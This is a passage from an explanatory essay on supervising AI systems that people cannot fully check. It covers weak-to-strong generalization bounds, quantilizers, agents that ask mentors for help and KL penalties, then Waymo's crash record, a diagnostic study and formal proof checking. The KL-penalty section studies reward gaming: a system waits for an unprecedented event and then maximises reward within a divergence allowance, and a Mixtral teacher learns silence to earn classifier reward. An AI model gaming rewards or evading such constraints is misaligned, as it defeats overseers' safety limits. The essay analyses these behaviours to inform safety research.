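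Standard classifiers also fail the convexity assumption, since the average of two of them is usually not a classifier of the same form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted average of k classifiers. This adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many classifiers.

Lower cross-entropy does not guarantee more correct answers. A supervisor that assigns a probability of 51 per cent to the right answer on every yes-or-no question is always right and has a cross-entropy of 0.67. A student that assigns the right answer 90 per cent on four-fifths of the questions and 40 per cent on the rest has a cross-entropy of 0.27 but is right only 80 per cent of the time.

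Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their method on four language datasets, with the smallest GPT-2 model supervising larger ones. The students had lower cross-entropy than their supervisor on all four. Under the theorem, the gain should have been at least as large as the misfit, apart from the error term, but it was consistently smaller. A major reason was that the truth lay outside the students' class, since the larger models made errors even after training on correct labels. When the researchers measured error against the best such model's predictions instead of the truth, the gain and misfit were much closer.

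### When the truth lies outside the class

Charikar and colleagues have a second theorem for this case. If the best function in the student's class has an error of ε, the bound gets an extra term of the order of √ε. This term can be large even when ε is small. When ε is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, nearly as large as the misfit of 0.12 in the example. Further terms account for the limited number of labels, and halving these terms takes 16 times as many labels.

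The effect is visible in their experiments on predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat. They compared students of eight supervisors and picked the one for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit was smallest. That student did have the lowest true error of the eight, but its error was 1.07, while this difference was only 0.90. All eight students had higher errors than the simple theorem allows.

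A misfit can even mean that the student is worse than its supervisor. In another experiment, Charikar and colleagues had the better network supervise the worse one, and the misfit measured how much worse the student was. The same thing happened when a two-layer network supervised an eight-layer network, which was larger but weaker because it had too little pretraining data to learn a good representation.

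In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) give exact limits for students whose class is a linear subspace, like a road without ends. Let M be the misfit. Let A be the floor, meaning the error of a student that trains on clean labels, which are correct independently of the supervisor. Then

M − 2√(AM) ≤ gain ≤ M + 2√(AM).

With a misfit of 0.12 and a floor of 0.01, the gain is between 0.05 and 0.19. If the floor rises to 0.03, the lower end of that range falls to zero. The misfit therefore guarantees a gain only if it is more than four times the floor. Measuring the floor requires clean labels, and a developer who has none must assume an upper limit on the floor instead.

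### Which errors the student inherits

Li and Cai also explain where the gain comes from. They divide the supervisor's error into a transmitted part, which the student's class can reproduce, and a filtered part, which it cannot. For students of this linear kind,

student's error = A + transmitted error,

gain = filtered error − A.

Suppose a dispatcher estimates trip times, and a student learns from those estimates a formula based on distance and traffic. If the dispatcher adds an unnecessary minute for every kilometre, the formula can reproduce the mistake, so the student inherits it in full. If the dispatcher also guesses too high for some streets and too low for others, in a pattern unrelated to distance or traffic, the formula cannot reproduce those errors, so the student drops them. The student also loses anything true that the dispatcher knows about particular streets, which is why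 the floor counts against the gain.

Two groups of supervisors with the same average error can therefore produce very different students. In Li and Cai's example, the average error of 5 is the sum of two components, 4 and 1, and the floor is 2. The student's error is 3 if it filters out the larger component, but 6, worse than the supervisors', if it inherits that component.

The most accurate supervisor may also be the wrong one to choose. Suppose the floor is 1. A supervisor with an error of 10 produces a student with an error of 1.1 if only 0.1 of those 10 units passes to the student, while a supervisor with an error of 4 produces a student with an error of 5 if all 4 units pass. Li and Cai prove that weighting several supervisors by their own prediction errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, as measured by how far the student's error exceeds the floor.

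A more flexible student has a lower error floor, but it can also reproduce more of its supervisor's errors. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that in the extreme case, where the student's class contains the supervisor's function, the student copies the supervisor and both the misfit and the gain are zero. A language model trained on human writing may be close to this case when people supervise it.

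### Filtering through limited data or training

A student that could represent all of its teacher's errors may still avoid some of them if it learns only part of the information in the teacher's labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) isolate this effect in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Teacher and student use the same linear model with p adjustable coefficients. The teacher fits a limited set of noisy labels, and the student fits the teacher's predictions on m new inputs.

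If m is at least p, the student recovers the teacher's coefficients exactly and so performs no better than the teacher. If m is smaller, the student keeps only part of what the teacher learned, favoring the directions in which the inputs vary most. It loses some of the teacher's knowledge and some of the teacher's error, and it outperforms the teacher if losing the error helps more than losing the knowledge hurts.

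In simulations with 400 coefficients, the student began to outperform its teacher at about 17 labels in one setting and about 38 in another, where fewer directions accounted for most of the variation. When the researchers made the teacher's training data noisier in the second setting, the student did better than the teacher with one or two labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with more. Zeinalpour and Najafi also prove that if the variation is spread widely enough, any number of labels below p helps, as long as it grows in proportion to p.

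In their other model, the student has more capacity than the teacher. Suppose there are 400 input variables, of which 20 matter, and the teacher has 16 random features and the student 320. According to their formulas, the student beats the teacher if it trains on between about 45 and 143 labels, or on more than about 650, but not on 300. The thresholds depend on how many variables matter, and in the first model on how noisy the teacher's data were. Someone who cannot check the answers is unlikely to know either quantity. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite distillation experiments with language models in which extra teacher labels eventually eliminated the student's lead.

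Stopping training early can have a similar effect. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study a narrow teacher network that learns the truth as well as its width allows, and an infinitely wide student that learns from the teacher's labels. They scale errors so that always predicting zero has an error of 1. If the student's training stops at the right time, its error is on the order of the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of around 0.01.

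The square of the teacher's error is also a lower limit on the student's error, whatever the target and whenever training stops. A teacher with an error of 0.7 cannot produce a student with an error below 0.49, so weak supervision in this model works best when the teacher is already good.

The student outperforms the teacher because it learns broad patterns before fine ones. When the target is a broad pattern, most of the teacher's errors lie in finer patterns, and the student can stop training before it learns them. If it never stops, it reproduces the teacher. The right time to stop depends on how fine the target pattern is, and when a target mixes broad and fine patterns, no single stopping time may suit both. The student's error can then be larger than the square of the teacher's error. Finding the right stopping time requires correct labels, as it did in Burns and colleagues' experiments.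 Oliveira and Paquette prove their results for a mathematical approximation to the networks and support the approximation with simulations.

Even ordinary training can filter out some of a teacher's errors. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model after each example and leaves some random error in the teacher. The student learns quickly along the strong directions in the data and barely moves along the weak ones, so it avoids much of that error.

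### Two possible truths

All of these gains depend on where the truth lies relative to what the student can learn. Li and Cai use a small example to show that unlabelled data may not reveal this. Each input consists of three fair coins, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The student can learn any weighted sum of u and z but cannot use v. Two supervisors give these labels:

supervisor 1: 2u + z + v,

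supervisor 2: −2u + z − v.

The correct answer is ½u + v in World 1 and −½u − v in World 2. Everything else is the same in both worlds, including the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the students trained on them.

| Source of labels | World 1: labels' error | World 1: student's error | World 2: labels' error | World 2: student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
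| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Equal mix | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 5/8 supervisor 1, 3/8 supervisor 2 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 3.56 | 3.00 |
| Clean labels | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Supervisor 1's student drops v from the labels. In World 1 the supervisor had v right, so dropping it makes the student's error 1 higher than the supervisor's. In World 2 the supervisor had the wrong sign on v, which added 4 to its error, while ignoring v adds only 1 to the student's, so the student gains 3. The misfit and the floor are both 1 in both worlds, and the formula gives limits on the gain of exactly −1 and +3.

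A procedure without clean labels cannot distinguish the two worlds. If it rates the student above supervisor 1, it is wrong in World 1, and if it rates the student below, it is wrong in World 2. Even if it chooses at random, it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Adding unlabelled data or training more students wouldn't help. In both worlds a student with clean labels would easily beat both supervisors, so the example is not a perverse one.

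The table also shows why a claim that a student is "better than the supervisor" must state exactly what the student is compared with. In World 1, supervisor 2's student has a lower error than its own supervisor (8.25 versus 11.25) but a much higher error than supervisor 1. Its performance gap recovered (PGR) would be 0.29, which looks respectable, but a firm with access to both supervisors would do better to use supervisor 1's answers directly. The student trained on the uneven mix has an error of 2, which is lower than the better supervisor's error but higher than that of the mixed labels it learned from. None of the students reaches the clean-label student's error of 1. Li and Cai prove that success against one of these benchmarks does not imply success against the others.

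Comparing supervisors with each other shows how their errors differ but not the error they share. If three dispatchers all add five minutes to every estimate, they agree perfectly. A shared error can also change the best way to weight the supervisors.

If the developer knows that the truth lies in the student's class, the gain for these linear students equals the misfit, so the developer can measure it without clean labels. The developer may still not know the best way to weight two supervisors. If the truth could be either ½u or −½u, every mix of the two supervisors has the same gain in both cases, but the best weight for supervisor 1 is 5/8 in the first case and 3/8 in the second.

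The possibilities also narrow if the developer knows exactly how each supervisor's predictions depend on the truth. The developer is then uncertain only about the parts of the truth that no supervisor could detect. This knowledge may be available when the supervisor is a simple statistical model, but Li and Cai treat it as unavailable for language models, and it is also unavailable for people.

### What clean labels cost

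Clean labels resolve the ambiguity, and Li and Cai calculate how many are needed. The number needed to tell whether one student beats its supervisor is proportional to the variance of the noise in the clean labels and inversely proportional to the square of the gain. Detecting a gain half as large therefore takes four times as many labels.

Testing several students at once requires few extra clean labels if all the comparisons depend on the same unknown quantity. In simulations with a 10 per cent chance of any mistake, 100 to 110 clean labels were enough for 2 to 256 duplicate comparisons. When the comparisons were independent, the number needed rose from 175 to 749.

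Choosing the best weights for several supervisors costs an amount that depends on d, the number of unresolved directions. These are the independent ways in which the candidate students differ that existing knowledge does not settle. With n clean labels, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is of the order of

noise variance × d / n,

and no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The value of d is at most one less than the number of supervisors, however many features the student has. With nine supervisors and a noise variance of 1, 400 clean labels reduce the loss to about 0.02. If information about how the supervisors learned brings d down from eight to two, about 100 labels can be enough.

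These numbers are small because the labels are used only to choose between a few candidates. Learning a task from scratch takes many more labels, but a developer who had plenty of clean ones could do without the weak supervisors. Suppose the target has about 1,000 effective dimensions, the noise variance is 1, d is eight, and the best mix of students has an error 0.5 above the floor. By Li and Cai's estimate, using weak supervisors to choose that mix has no advantage beyond about 2,000 clean labels.

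The calculation assumes that the clean labels are a random sample of the inputs the student will face. Even a random sample of 500 labels has a 61 per cent chance of missing a situation that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. If people can label only the routine tasks, the sample isn't random, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the student's performance on hard tasks.

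### How far results for linear students reach

Li and Cai's results apply to squared error and to students that respond linearly to their labels, so that training on a mix of two sets of labels gives the same mix of the two students. A final layer on top of a frozen network meets this condition if the developer uses the same training settings each time, but ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the whole network, does not. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. The misfit theorem needs only convexity, and Charikar and colleagues found that the theorem held at least qualitatively in some experiments without convexity.

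Wu and colleagues give a reason to expect results for linear models to carry over to language models. Very wide networks behave during training like linear models with fixed features, and earlier research found that this approximately describes how language models behave during fine-tuning. The approximation is worse when training changes a model's features substantially. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning clearly outperformed training only a classifier, so a theorem about final layers can leave out much of what full fine-tuning achieves.

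Even outside the linear case, nobody can certify a gain from unlabelled data alone, because the data fit equally well whether the truth matches the supervisor or the student. A developer without clean labels therefore has to assume something about the truth. The misfit theorem, for example, assumes that it lies in the student's class. The developer can test that assumption on tasks with known answers, by training the student on clean labels and measuring the floor, but then has to assume that the floor is as low on the tasks nobody can mark.

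## Bounding harm by staying close to human behaviour

A developer who cannot tell how good a system's decisions are may still be able to limit the harm they do. People have made many kinds of decision millions of times with few disasters, so their behaviour is a guide to what is fairly safe as well as to what works. A system that stays close to that behaviour should also rarely cause such disasters, even if nobody has described them in advance.

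### Choosing from the top of the human range

Jessica Taylor turned this idea into a theorem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her method, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely people are to take each one. It ranks the actions by a score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its base probability. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates people. As q approaches zero, it comes close to always taking the highest-scoring action that a person might take.

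Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q, so rescaling them to add up to one divides each by q. It never takes any of the others. Therefore

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.

If c(a) is the harm that action a causes, and is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

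quantilizer's expected harm ≤ (1/q) × people's expected harm.

If people cause a disaster in one decision in a million and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes a disaster in at most one decision in 10,000 (100 × 1/1,000,000). It reaches that limit only if all the disastrous actions are among the top-scoring 1 per cent. The developer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, because the inequality holds for every c.

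No other method gets a higher score than a quantilizer under the same limit. If a policy were more than 1/q times as likely as people to take some action, it would break the limit in the case where only that action is harmful. The highest-scoring policy within the limit therefore gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, as a quantilizer does.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. The system draws n actions from the base distribution D and takes the one with the highest score. It can take action a only if a is among the draws, which has probability at most n × D(a), so expected harm rises by at most a factor of n. The table gives the limits for both methods when people cause one disaster per million decisions.

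| Top fraction kept by a quantilizer | Draws in best-of-n | Limit on disasters per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | None |

Stronger selection raises the score but weakens the guarantee, until the guarantee rules nothing out. The limits also apply to each decision separately, so the risk accumulates over many decisions. If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 per decision, a system that makes 1,000 decisions has nearly a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster.

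A series of decisions can be more dangerous than this if the harm comes from their combination. Suppose couriers skip each rest break half the time, independently, and a courier who skips ten in a row will crash. Human couriers skip all ten in one of every 1,024 series. If skipping a break always scores higher, a quantilizer that keeps the top half of the options at each break skips all ten every time, so q = 0.5 multiplies the harm by 1,024. Applying the same q to whole series of ten would at most double the harm, but the system would then have to rank complete plans. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

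### Hidden benefits

The quantilizer bound limits harm but does not protect benefits that the score leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides the true reward into a score that the system can observe and a hidden remainder. Suppose 90 per cent of what people do has a hidden benefit of 1, and the top-scoring 10 per cent has a hidden harm of 9. People's average hidden reward is then zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes only the harmful actions, so it does 9 units of harm every time. This is ten times people's average harm of 0.9, as the bound allows, but the quantilizer produces none of the benefits that offset the harm in people's behaviour.

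Carey proves that quantilization gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits are limited. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If only the harms are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or fully maximising the score, not from anything in between.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the true aim was to keep moving. Systems that maximised the score did badly on the true reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was video pinball, the only task where hidden benefits had an upper limit and the theorem applied. The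 trained systems only approximated true quantilizers, so they could fall short of the theorem's guarantee.

*when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions that a real task would have to meet for quantilization to suit it. Doing somewhat better than a person must be enough, everything important must appear in either the score or the demonstrations, and the system must not make rare but very large benefits rarer. The post leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

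### Asking a mentor

A system can also avoid harm by handing unfamiliar decisions to a person. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that does this. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models. This pessimism gives it little reason to try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. It is more likely to do so when the mentor might earn much more reward than the agent's own worst case.

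Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also limit the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause some event, such as a chemical spill. Among its possible models is one that matches the real world until a spill happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until there is a spill, no evidence can distinguish this model from the truth. As long as the agent keeps the model, causing a spill has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent does something else or asks. The probability that it causes the first spill is at most

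(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is its initial belief in the true model and c is the weight of the spill model relative to the true one. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping this probability below 1 per cent requires a β of 0.99999.

The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's candidates, and that a program within set limits on time and memory could recognise the event. The calculations are impractical except for very simple sets of models. The performance results hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes.

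The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. But as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program within similar limits can identify such actions. It therefore outperforms the mentor mainly by choosing better among actions the mentor might take.

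Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, looked for guarantees with definite rates. They assume that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. They prove that, despite this assumption, a system whose rate of asking its mentor for help falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Small risks accumulate over many decisions. If each of a million decisions carries a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is about 0.005 per cent.

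A positive result is possible when the mentor's policy also belongs to a class that a system could learn if mistakes were harmless. The system predicts the mentor's action and takes it only if the mentor has done the same in a similar situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It makes few mistakes, and each adds little risk because the action was right in a similar situation. As the number of decisions grows, the system's total extra risk compared with the mentor's and its rate of asking both fall towards zero.

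Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to systems that must also earn reward when some actions permanently change what is possible later. The average reward lost per step compared with the mentor, and the rate of asking, both fall to zero. For avoiding catastrophe alone, their limit on the share of decisions that require help shrinks in proportion to

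T^(−1/(2n + 2)),

where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million decisions give a limit of about 3 per cent when n is 1, but 53 per cent when n is 10. Getting down to 10 per cent with ten dimensions would take 10²² decisions. The reason is that the mentor's answers have to cover the space of situations. Ten evenly spaced points cover a line as densely as ten billion cover a ten-dimensional cube.

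These guarantees compare the system with its mentor, so they are worth little if the mentor is careless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy (2019) had earlier proved that the system can even approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. However, that proof assumes finitely many situations and possible worlds.

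### Penalties for departing from an imitator

Developers of chat assistants usually train a model to imitate human text, then train it to maximise reward while penalising its KL divergence from the original imitator. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to human behaviour and prevent reward over-optimization.

A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a quantilizer's limit. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, no action is more than 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the divergence is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The reverse does not hold. Consider a policy that causes a one-in-a-million disaster 38 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves as people do. Its divergence is

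0.38 × ln(0.38/0.000001) + 0.62 × ln(0.62/0.999999) ≈ 4.59,

which is also within 4.6. KL divergence averages over what the policy does, so a policy can spend its whole allowance on one kind of action. It does keep impossible actions impossible, because giving any probability to an action that the base distribution rules out makes the divergence infinite.

However, an imitator may give some probability to actions that people would never take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a policy can be close to an imitator and infinitely far from the person it imitates. Suppose a surgeon would never operate without anaesthetic, but the imitator was trained on too little data to rule this out and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A system that operates without anaesthetic once in 1,000 times then incurs no penalty for departing from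 the imitator.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of human behaviour, giving more weight to shorter programs. One explanation is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event, and from then on do whatever maximises the system's reward. No recording can count against this explanation, because the event has never happened. If the added instructions take 100 bits, the imitator must give this explanation at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the ordinary one. A system could then wait for the event and maximise its reward from that point on, while diverging from the imitator by only about 69 nats (100 × ln 2) in total, however long it continues. More recordings barely help, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

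Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. The model played a teacher talking to a student, and training rewarded it when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With an allowance of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, after which the student often said nothing either. The teacher used most of this allowance at the start, because once both were silent the imitator predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, rated the original teacher above the 20-nat version in 89 per cent of comparisons and above the 10-nat version in 85 per cent.

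Silence was no less common when the conversations were longer but the total allowance stayed the same, so a low average penalty per word offers little reassurance. The experiment used only three or four training runs at each allowance, and the researchers discarded one that had learned poorly. It also doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, since silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal imitator is unrealistic.

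One reply is that a system able to work out what earns reward in a new situation can probably also work out what a person would do there. This would help if the imitator could predict behaviour as well as the system identifies reward, but goals can be easier to extend to new situations than behaviour is. For example, someone can recognise a won chess game without being able to predict the moves that led to it.

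Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda define in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the person gives it, and the remaining probability goes to asking for help. If one explanation has the person braking 60 per cent of the time and swerving 40 per cent, and another has them braking 30 per cent and swerving 70 per cent, the imitator brakes 30 per cent of the time, swerves 40 per cent and asks for help 30 per cent. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator is no more likely than the person to take any given action. Any policy within a given divergence of this imitator is then also within that divergence of the person.

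The cautious imitator's probability of asking also falls over time. The cubes of this probability at each step add up to a finite total, S, so the probability is 10 per cent or more on at most 1,000 × S steps. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate one, but they are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

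### Actions no person would take

All these methods limit harm by limiting novelty, and some of the best actions may be ones that no person would take. A quantilizer based on couriers' past routes can never use a new tunnel. Rare actions are a problem too. To take an action every time when people take it with probability p, a system has to multiply its frequency by 1/p, so the limit on harm becomes

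people's harm rate / p.

If people take the superior action once in ten million decisions and cause a disaster once in a million, this limit is 10, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is informative only if people take the action more often than they cause the disaster. The action may still be safe, but showing that requires evidence other than its resemblance to human behaviour.

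Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They describe their proposal as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and say they have no route to the highest performance. Their proposal may be enough for a courier firm that would be happy to match its best drivers every day, but not for a laboratory that wants a treatment no doctor has thought of.

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano considers how to train a system to play a video game as well as possible without doing anything a human wouldn't. The system is trained to fool a classifier that distinguishes its play from a person's, as in generative adversarial imitation learning. Suppose the person sometimes collects a star, which the system cannot learn to do. The classifier may use stars to identify human play, and the system may then keep trying to collect them and score badly, even if it could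 have matched the person's score in another way. Christiano's remedy is for the person to stop collecting stars and demonstrate a good game that the system can imitate. Imitating a person can be harder than achieving what the person wanted, and trying to do so can make the system perform worse without making it safer.

Christiano also argues that imitation need not stop at human level, because the demonstrators can use AI systems themselves. A courier with a route planner might take the tunnel, which would bring that route within the base distribution. But the bound would then have to use the harm rate of people with AI help, who have a much shorter record. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that they cause fewer than one disaster per million decisions would take about three million decisions without a disaster.

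## Reference points in fields where machines already outperform people

Driverless cars are one of the few AI systems with a long enough safety record for calculations of this kind. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to its analysis, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

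### Crash rates and the average driver

The human crash rate is harder to establish than Waymo's. Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury to the national road safety regulator, but a crash between human drivers enters the records only if the police hear of it. To estimate the human rate, Waymo uses police records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because the regulator estimates that 32 per cent of them go unreported.

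Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human crash rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. Waymo also counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes, because a crash in the police data involves 1.8 vehicles on average. Counting each human crash only once would make people look nearly twice as safe.

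The figures for each city show how much the reduction depends on the people in the comparison.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

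Waymo's cars crashed less often in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but the reduction compared with human drivers was smaller in Phoenix because human drivers there have far fewer injury crashes. These crash rates don't measure how many of Waymo's remaining crashes a better driver could have avoided.

The average also combines very different kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, though they are counted regardless of fault and include cases where another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

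The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones, because Waymo wanted to measure its effect on current road safety. In simulations, Waymo also uses a stricter benchmark, a sober driver who is watching the hazard. Such drivers have no known crash rate because nobody records how many miles they drive. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles came closer to this benchmark by looking at drivers of newer cars. Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers, and 92 per cent fewer than drivers in general.

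Waymo makes a separate case that its cars are safe enough before it releases a new version, and doesn't present the crash comparison as proof of that. The comparison pools miles from many versions of the software, so it describes how the fleet has driven in the past better than how it drives now. It has no separate result for deaths because Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to detect a difference reliably.

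### The freeway pause

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of the cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo had already stopped freeway rides once that year, and had told federal regulators of more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. This time it stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

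The 82 per cent figure could not have revealed this problem. It excludes freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a comparison. Even if it had included them, it counts only crashes that injure someone, and Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. Cars could repeatedly drive into closed work zones without changing the figure until one hit and injured a road worker.

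Because Waymo's cars share software, one flaw can affect every car that meets the same conditions, whereas human drivers who misread a closure mostly do so independently. This risk may not appear in an average over past miles. Still, the incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, because nobody has published the crash rates needed to compare them.

### The careful and competent driver

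Lawmakers have tried to set a higher standard than the average driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer than they would be without the vehicles. The phrase echoes the Road Traffic Act 1988, under which driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver.

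This comparator leaves out the drunk and distracted drivers who raise the average crash rate. If Waymo's 82 per cent reduction carried over to British roads, its cars would be safer than careful drivers as long as those drivers had more than 18 injury crashes for every 100 that average drivers have over the same distance. Checking this would require the mileage of careful drivers, which Waymo could not find. The Act also requires a vehicle to have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so driving into a closed road could count against it even if nobody was hurt.

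UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a simulated attentive human driver to judge which collisions are preventable when another car cuts in. This driver needs 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 19 metres before the driver starts braking.

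Engineers can apply this standard to a single situation before anyone has crashed, and it doesn't depend on how well local people drive. But a car able to start braking after 0.2 seconds could react as slowly as the simulated driver, hit someone it could have missed, and still meet the standard, because the simulated driver would have hit them too. The regulation also requires a system to avoid any collision it safely can, but its numerical model is limited to what a skilled person could do.

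### Diagnoses with a known answer

Microsoft's diagnostic study of October 2026 had an answer key, so its scores show how far the system and the physicians each fell short of perfect, as well as the gap between them. On very hard cases, the system scored 83 per cent and the physicians 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. The system's lead fell from 47 points to 33, mostly because the physicians did better, while its own shortfall rose only from 17 points to 20. Reporting only the lead would suggest that the system was much worse on typical cases than on very hard ones.

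The hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes difficult cases with their final diagnoses. In the version of the test that Microsoft researchers described in 2025, the participant started with a short summary of the patient and then asked questions or ordered tests. A language model with access to the full case supplied the findings. If the participant ordered a test that was not in the case report, the model generated a result consistent with the rest of the case. Another language model compared the participant's final answer with the published diagnosis.

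The score therefore measures how often a participant reaches the original doctors' diagnosis when given accurate answers to every question. Real patients forget symptoms or get worse while they wait for a scan. A doctor also has to decide whether to treat before the diagnosis is certain, and a correct final answer doesn't show that the treatment would have gone well.

The answer key also depends on what doctors already know. Journals tend to publish cases that someone eventually solved, so the hard set is weak evidence of how a system would do on patients whose illness nobody identified. If the system found a better explanation than the published one, the test would mark it wrong. The hard cases also leave out healthy people with a harmless ache. A system that flagged a possible rare disease in everyone could do well on this set and cause much needless testing in a clinic.

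### Proofs that a computer can check

In formal mathematics, a system can solve a problem that no person has solved, and a computer can confirm that the solution is correct. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. The check is the same whether the author is a person or a machine, and it works even if no person could follow the argument.

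Formal proof checking removes both the human comparator and the human judge, who can be persuaded. The checker applies the same scrutiny to every line, even in a proof of a million lines. People have much less left to check. They need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the claim they had in mind and that the proof uses only axioms they intended to allow.

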